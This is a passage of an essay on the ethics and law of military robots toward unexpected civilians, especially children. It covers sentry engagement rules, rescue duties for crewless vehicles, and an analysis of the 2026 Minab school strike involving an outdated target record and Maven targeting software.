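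The most serious objection is the danger to soldiers. An attacker who destroys the robot may reach the soldiers asleep behind it. Suppose that losing the robot would raise each of 20 soldiers' chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 expected deaths in total. If the figure at the fence has a 10% chance of being a child, firing causes 0.1 expected civilian deaths, five times as many, so holding fire is clearly better. But if the figure is probably carrying a bomb and is ten metres from a barracks, waiting could lead to many deaths.

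Much therefore depends on where the army puts the robot. If it stands 150 metres in front of the barracks, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second needs 100 seconds to get from the robot to the barracks. The guards can use that time to wake up, take cover and look at the figure themselves. If the robot stands against the barracks wall, the guards lose that time, and the army has created the emergency that it may later use as an excuse for shooting.

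*Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019) describes a fictional case that the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies put to Dutch military, legal, technical and ethics experts. Insurgents are expected to attack a camp of 1,800 exhausted Dutch soldiers in the Central African Republic. A Danish unit offers armed ground robots that patrol outside the camp on random routes and fire lasers without human approval. The only alternative mentioned is to station almost all the soldiers outside the perimeter in shifts.

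No civilians work in the camp or live near it, and the robots would never fire into it. The experts still agreed that the Dutch could not use them under those conditions, largely because the troops did not know what would make the robots fire. One invented case proves little about real robots, but the experts' reason applies more widely. A commander who cannot predict when her robots will shoot cannot tell whether they will protect her soldiers, let alone promise that they will spare a shepherd's daughter who wanders near the camp.

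The scarcity of robots is a weaker objection. An army with only three robots may be unable to replace one for weeks, and the gap may put people in danger. That danger matters, though the army can fill the gap with guards, cameras or a ditch. The shortage itself should not lower the standard of care, because an army could then reduce its duties to civilians by buying fewer robots.

The risk of capture is harder to dismiss. If a robot never defends itself, a few men with a pickup truck could take its gun and software, and the gun might later kill other civilians. *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms* (Retter, 2024) discusses a related problem and sets out the case against arming such robots. On this argument, medics may carry weapons because nobody can expect them to sacrifice themselves to an unlawful attack, but a robot has no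 life to defend.

She still thinks these robots should be able to defend themselves and their patients, because a working robot can go on to help other wounded people. She would require high certainty that an attack is unlawful, a way to communicate with the attacker, and non-lethal responses before lethal ones. Her argument rests on the patients' lives, not on any right of the robot's. It is strongest when the robot is carrying a wounded person and weaker when it is empty, because the robot might then harm someone for the sake of patients it may never have.

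A sentry has even less need to kill to defend itself. It can back away, sound an alarm, lock its gun and erase its software. It should not carry an explosive that goes off when someone tampers with the sentry, because that would turn it into a mine. Children climb on strange machines and pull at loose parts, and a child who does this to a sentry is not attacking it.

### A rule for the sentry

These arguments suggest a rule that the army could write into the sentry's software and its guards' orders. When an unidentified person approaches, the robot takes the following steps, going on to the next only if doubt or danger remains:

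1. It treats the person as a civilian, alerts a guard and keeps its gun pointed away.
2. It gives a warning in the local language and with lights, and it does not count a failure to respond as evidence of hostility.
3. It waits, or moves to get a clearer view, if that does not put the person in more danger.
4. If only the robot is at risk, it retreats. If it cannot retreat, it locks its gun and lets the person damage or take it.
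5. If people are at risk, it blocks the way or uses another harmless means of delay while a guard decides what to do.
6. It fires only if a guard who has seen the images approves.

If the army allows the robot to fire without approval, the last step needs stricter conditions. The robot must have clear evidence that the person is attacking people, milder means must have failed or be useless, and the person must plainly be an adult.

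Under this rule, a six-year-old who walks up to the fence at dusk with a stick reaches the third step, where a closer look shows that she is a child. If she hits the robot with the stick, it backs away. A saboteur who comes to destroy the robot may succeed. If a base loses two $200,000 robots a year this way, the rule costs $400,000 a year, which the army should budget for when it buys them. The rule protects the guards less than one that lets the robot fire early, so it suits a fence with open ground behind it better than the door of a crowded building.

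### The legal duty to help

Holding fire does not get a lost or injured child to safety. Margalit and Walzer distinguish sparing people from rescuing them. They do not think that Israel, by sending soldiers to free its hostages at Entebbe, Uganda, in 1976, committed itself to doing the same for the citizens of other states. In a later exchange of letters with Sternhell, they add that the United States does not owe Afghans the health care it owes Americans. Morally, then, an army's duty to rescue strangers is probably weaker than its duty not to shoot them.

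The law of war nevertheless requires some help for everyone. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention requires armies to respect and protect wounded and sick soldiers. Retter explains that respecting them means not attacking them, and protecting them means coming to their defence. Article 15 requires the parties to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the wounded, and Article 18 of the Second Convention requires the same for the shipwrecked after a battle at sea. Additional Protocol I defines the wounded and the shipwrecked to include civilians, and requires that they receive medical care as far as practicable.

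A lost but unhurt child falls outside the definition of the wounded. The duty in Article 77 to give children care and aid may still cover her. Article 24 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also requires the parties to ensure that children under 15 whom the war has orphaned or separated from their families "are not left to their own resources".

These duties fall on the parties to the conflict, not on their vehicles. Retter notes that the duty to collect the wounded is not absolute, because medics need not take disproportionate risks. A robot removes that limit, so an army with a robot that can reach a wounded girl under fire cannot cite the danger to medics as a reason not to send it. It may have other good reasons, such as needing the robot for someone more badly hurt.

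The duty to take "all possible measures" therefore becomes more demanding as armies buy more machines. If a supply robot passes a wounded child and records her on video, its army has information that a crew would have reported. The army can hardly claim that reporting her was impossible because nobody connected the camera to an alarm.

### What a vehicle can do for a child

A crewless vehicle can't bandage a wound or comfort a frightened child. The things it can do also carry risks for her:

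| Response | How it helps | Risk to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The vehicle does not hit her, and its cameras keep her in view | The vehicle behind may swerve and hit her |
| Report to its operator | People who can judge the situation learn where she is | Nobody may come, and a poor description could make her sound like an intruder |
| Stay | Rescuers can find her, and the vehicle can shield her from traffic | The enemy may attack the vehicle while she is beside it |
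| Carry her | She gets away from fire, cold or drowning quickly | Moving her may worsen her injuries, separate her from her family or take her to a base under attack |
| Call for help aloud or by open radio | Parents or medics nearby may come | Fighters may hear too, and rescuers may walk into danger |

Reporting should be automatic because it takes little effort and seldom makes her situation worse. Deciding whether to stay is harder. An empty truck behind the lines can wait beside her for an hour, but an ammunition truck near the front is a military target and could explode. The ammunition truck should normally report her, move a safe distance away and keep a camera on her if it can.

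Carrying a child needs a person's judgement. Retter describes the Battlefield Extraction-Assist Robot, which can lift a wounded soldier under a human operator's control, though there are plans to make it more autonomous. A machine built to lift an adult may not hold a toddler securely. It also cannot tell from her cries whether she has a broken back or wants her mother, who has gone to fetch water. An operator should look at her before the machine lifts her, unless she is about to die where she is.

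At sea, waiting is more dangerous because a child in cold water may drown before anyone arrives. Under Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require the master of a ship to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, as far as he can without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. A vessel with nobody aboard has no obvious master. The state could assign the master's duty to the person who controls the vessel from shore, or to the officer who sent it out if nobody controls it. With no crew or passengers, only danger to the vessel would count against helping.

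A small crewless boat might be unable to lift a person out of the water, but it could slow down, keep its propeller away from them, release a float and broadcast their position. Designers should add a float and a low step with handholds, since the person probably could not climb a smooth hull. A boat that carries explosives to ram enemy ships should release the float and move away rather than let the person hold on to it.

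### The supply truck and the ambush

In the truck case, the duty not to run over the child in the road is different from the duty to help her if she is hurt or lost. An army may sometimes put the safety of a convoy before staying to help, but it has far less reason to let a truck drive into her.

Suppose a crewless truck leads a convoy with soldiers in the vehicles behind it, and a girl is standing in the road with no room to pass. Driving on would have a 90% chance of killing her. Stopping would raise the chance of an ambush by two percentage points, and an ambush would kill two soldiers on average, so stopping would add 0.04 expected deaths. Driving on would therefore cause more than 20 times as many expected deaths as it would prevent. The two would be equal only if stopping raised the chance of an ambush by 45 percentage points.

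Even then, the army would be choosing to kill her itself to prevent an enemy from killing others. In the extreme case that 30 soldiers would certainly die if the truck stopped, some people would think driving on was the lesser evil. But the truck's software could not determine that an ambush was certain, and an exception written for that case would also apply to many children on roads with no ambush. The truck should always brake for a person in its path, and nobody should be able to switch this off to save time.

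If the whole convoy is crewless, stopping endangers only the trucks and their cargo. The cargo may still matter a lot, for example if it is blood for a field hospital. In that case, the planner should count the patients who would die without it, but not the price of the trucks, and should send the blood by more than one route.

The trucks can brake for the girl and then move again. If the lead truck halts 20 metres short of her, it has room to reverse, or to steer around her once the way is clear. Moving also matters for her safety, because an attack on a stationary ammunition truck could kill her too. An operator can use the loudspeaker to ask nearby adults to fetch her.

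Civilians' protection comes mostly from the speed someone chose beforehand. If a truck takes half a second to react and then slows by six metres per second every second, it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 52 metres from 80. A planner who fears an ambush may want the convoy to drive through a village at 80. If a child then runs out 40 metres ahead, the truck will hit her even if its brakes and software work perfectly. The planner should send the convoy around the village or have it slow down, or wait for an escort if neither is safe enough for the soldiers.

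A child already lying hurt beside the road when the convoy arrives is a different case, because the convoy has not endangered her. The trucks should report her position at once. If there are medics in the convoy, their commander has to weigh her need against the danger of stopping. If there are none, a truck that stays may do little except attract fire. But if one of the trucks injured her, the army has a much stronger duty to get her to a doctor and should accept more danger to its vehicles and cargo.

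Giving children food can also endanger them. If trucks carrying food stopped and released some whenever a child came near, children would soon learn to run towards them. An army that wants to feed a village should send the food separately and have people hand it out away from the road.

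## The Minab school strike and an outdated target record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during the school day. Most of the dead were children. The weapons were not autonomous, because people had approved the target and set the coordinates to which the cruise missiles flew. The published reporting does not show that software chose the school unaided.

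The Minab strike is relevant to what armies owe unexpected children. The children were in their own school on an ordinary school day, but the planners apparently did not expect them because a military database still listed the building as part of a naval base. An autonomous weapon relying on that database could have made the same mistake.

### The strike and the death toll

The air strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time. According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), a resident reported that staff began contacting parents at about 10:00, asking them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the missiles hit the school at 10:45. Etemad Online (2026), the website of an Iranian newspaper, puts the strike at 11:20 and reports that pupils sheltering in the prayer hall died instantly.

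Amnesty International (2026) found evidence of a direct hit on the school and of hits on 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes the damage to accurate guided munitions rather than stray weapons. The mistake therefore seems to have been in the choice of target.

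Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 180. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) and Etemad both give 156, and O'Connor reports that 120 of them were children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. A Bloomberg investigation, republished by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty gives 168, including over 100 children, and Lawfare gives at least 175.

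Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. It quotes an Iranian-American journalist who objected in March that all the figures came from the regime. That was a fair reason for caution then, but the later counts are close to one another and leave little doubt that at least a hundred children died.

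### What the United States has acknowledged

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The closest it has come is testimony from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. He said the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a second Bloomberg report. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

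The evidence against his suggestion is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. By 5 March, Reuters had learned that investigators in an initial military inquiry thought American forces were probably responsible. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours.

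Centcom appointed a general from outside the command to lead a full investigation. In *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Stewart and Ali (2026) report that Democratic senators asked in July for the findings within a week. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays another Bloomberg story, in which advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told staff in October that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November, O'Connor writes, and apparently had not by December.

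In September, United Nations investigators said they had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. They concluded that the Americans did not do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Their report is not a court judgment and is not legally binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

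### How the school stayed on the target list

Much of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's investigation. They were limited in what they could share, and outsiders cannot check their account against the report. The evidence about the site is firmer because anyone can examine it.

The school stood on land that had once been inside the IRGC compound, less than 100 yards from a naval installation. Satellite images show that a wall was built between the school and the compound, which Amnesty's analysis dates to between 2013 and 2016, and that separate entrances were apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and was active on social media.

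Unnamed officials say an American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019. But the analyst's system was not connected to the main intelligence database that planners use for targeting. Seven years later, that database still listed the building as an IRGC facility.

Centcom staff reportedly created the coordinates from this old record, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, without comparing it with current images. According to a New York Times report cited by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, officers should consult a separate agency that holds satellite imagery when such a record is out of date. But an officer who does not know that the record is out of date has no reason under this procedure to consult that agency.

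The planners also had only days to assess over 1,000 potential targets after negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, according to The New Indian Express. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, targeting software that combines more than 150 sources of data. Officials say it cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for the strikes.

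Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before launch. Officials told Bloomberg that reviewers remained highly confident at every stage that the site was military. The presumption of civilian status applies when there is doubt, and apparently none of the reviewers had any, so it did not protect the children.

Most of the staff whose job was to raise such doubts had gone. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, according to officials involved in the investigation. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine in recent years. They normally included a map of civilian life around the target and options for a less dangerous strike. The officials could not say whether a review would have exposed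 the error.

### The dispute over the software's role

Former officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, because people maintained the data that went into Maven. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information and no older pictures for comparison had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A Palantir spokesperson similarly said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

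Critics think this defence overlooks how the software changed the work around it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can do harm without creating an error, by amplifying existing failures and making them part of an institution's routine. Defense One (2026) published the more specific charge that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate its steps. The criticism is compatible with the defence, because the error about the school was human and years old, but a faster process gave people less chance to find it.

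Unnamed officials say the software may have contributed in another way, because some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says Maven was not meant to do this, and investigators do not know where the expectation came from. Two people familiar with the company's contracts said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. If so, each side could believe the other was checking the age of the record. A planner might have checked it herself if she had known the software would not.

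How much difference this made is uncertain. A slower staff using the same record without AI could also have approved a strike on the same building, and nobody has shown otherwise. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing tasks. His explanation fits the known facts better than a software malfunction or simple carelessness does.

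### Safeguards that might have saved the children

A missile with minimal restraint, which may refuse only plainly wrongful attacks, could have turned away if it had recognised the school. A detector that looks for people would have missed the pupils in the prayer hall because they were indoors, so the missile's seeker would have had to recognise the building itself. The play markings were clear from a satellite, but a missile approaching low and fast might not have had a view of them, and no published test shows that a seeker can tell a school from a barracks in these conditions.

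Programmers could instead load the locations of schools in advance. If they took the list from the military database, the school would be missing and the missile would continue. If they used public maps that included the school, the safeguard would probably work, but an army could then compare the target coordinates with those maps before launch, without a check on board. The onboard check would be more expensive and would add protection only if new information arrived during the flight.

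A check between the two missiles might also have saved some lives. Etemad says the second missile followed shortly after the first, while Fox News mentions reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart. An observer with a current picture of the site might have had time to stop the second strike if the gap was 40 minutes, but almost nobody could have stopped it within a minute or two.

**Better human verification** had the best chance of working, because the evidence already existed. An analyst could have found it by comparing old and new satellite pictures, searching for the school online or reading the note from 2019. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that in recent years American forces had relied on several intelligence sources, advisers on civilian life and confirmation of a target's status before approving a strike.

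Adding reviewers would have helped little unless at least one of them used a source the others had not. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of missing such an error. If they investigate independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they all look only at the same database entry, the fifth reviewer adds almost nothing to the first.

The check would not necessarily have delayed the war for long. If comparing old and new pictures takes half an hour per site, 25 analysts working eight-hour days could check 1,000 sites in two and a half days. These figures are assumptions, and some sites would take longer. But most buildings on the list had presumably been there for years, so analysts could have started before the negotiations failed.

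The ICRC proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, so the limit would not have applied to the missiles that hit the school. Even if it had covered every weapon, the planners would have thought they were obeying it, because the record described a naval base, which is military by nature. The ICRC's further limit to places without civilians would have failed for the same reason.

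A narrower rule, allowing a weapon to strike only objects whose military nature its sensors can confirm on arrival, such as warships and tanks, might have protected the school, because sensors cannot confirm whether a two-storey building houses sailors or pupils. But the rule would also have protected real barracks and headquarters, and few armies would accept it for every weapon.

An army could give each database entry an expiry date, so that nobody can add a building to the target list unless an analyst has confirmed its use within, say, the past 90 days. Even a yearly check would have given analysts about eight chances to notice the school after 2017. These checks would have worked only if analysts had looked at new pictures instead of renewing the old entry, and if a commander had been willing to leave an unconfirmed building off the list when the government was demanding an overwhelming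 attack.

Leaving one building out of the attack seems a small sacrifice. By Amnesty's count, the attack hit 12 other structures in the compound and more than 1,000 targets across Iran in the first 24 hours. If the record had expired, the campaign could still have gone ahead, leaving out that one building until someone had looked at it.

All these safeguards aim to correct the mistake about the building, but attacking at a different time could have protected the pupils even if nobody had discovered the mistake. The school would probably have been almost empty at night. However, families are at home then, the planners may have had military reasons to begin by day, and waiting might have given the IRGC time to leave. Still, a rule that commanders attack fixed sites beside a town when the fewest civilians are likely to be around could protect people even when the target database contains errors.

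The timing of the strike would have mattered even if the target record had been correct. Planners who knew about the school would not have aimed at it, but they might still have struck the structures next door, within 100 yards of the classrooms. They would then have had to judge whether the danger to the pupils was excessive and whether the attack could wait until the pupils had gone home. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. Iran shares responsibility for that, since each side has a legal duty to keep military sites away from civilians as far as it can, but the attacker is still bound by its own duties.

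### Changes since the strike

Centcom, Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a proposed target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom has added more public information about civilian life near targets and tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

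These changes address the right failure. Software can compare pictures of thousands of buildings without fatigue and search the public web for a school's name in seconds. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the person gave no figures and nobody has published how many errors the software missed.

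Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian, and the software flags eight of them along with 5% of the genuine military sites. Analysts who have only days can then closely examine about 58 flagged sites instead of all 1,000. Two civilian sites remain unflagged. One of them stays on the target list if analysts keep checking unflagged sites and catch half of the remaining mistakes, but both stay if analysts treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military.

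The second outcome is a real danger at Centcom, where some staff reportedly trusted Maven to find stale intelligence before it was built to do that. They now have more reason to trust it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of the intelligence.

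The software may also repeat the database's errors. If it gives more weight to the official record than to a school's website, it will tend to confirm what the planners already believe. Engineers could reduce this risk by having one check ignore the military classification and estimate the building's use from pictures and public sources alone. A person would then review any case where the estimate and the classification disagree. An enemy could exploit this check by adding false schools to public maps, but that would usually waste only some of an analyst's time, a much smaller harm than the hundred deaths that can result from striking a real school nobody checked.

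Lewis thinks how an army checks the results of its strikes matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. An army that does not study those results cannot tell whether its tools are improving. He adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Centcom has now asked for some of these features, but the reported changes do not include rehiring the civilian-protection staff, who could have studied the effects of strikes and told engineers what the software was missing. In *From Promise to Peril*, Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue that the wider retreat from civilian-protection work has contributed to more civilian casualties and left victims without redress.

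Maven also cannot correct the military's main databases on its own. That limit is worth keeping, because a program that could rewrite those records might also mislabel a school as a barracks. But if the software flags a building and planners only drop it from that day's list, whoever plans the next attack will still find the old entry. A named person therefore has to correct the record after each confirmed error, and an analyst who notices a playground has to be able to note it where planners will see it.
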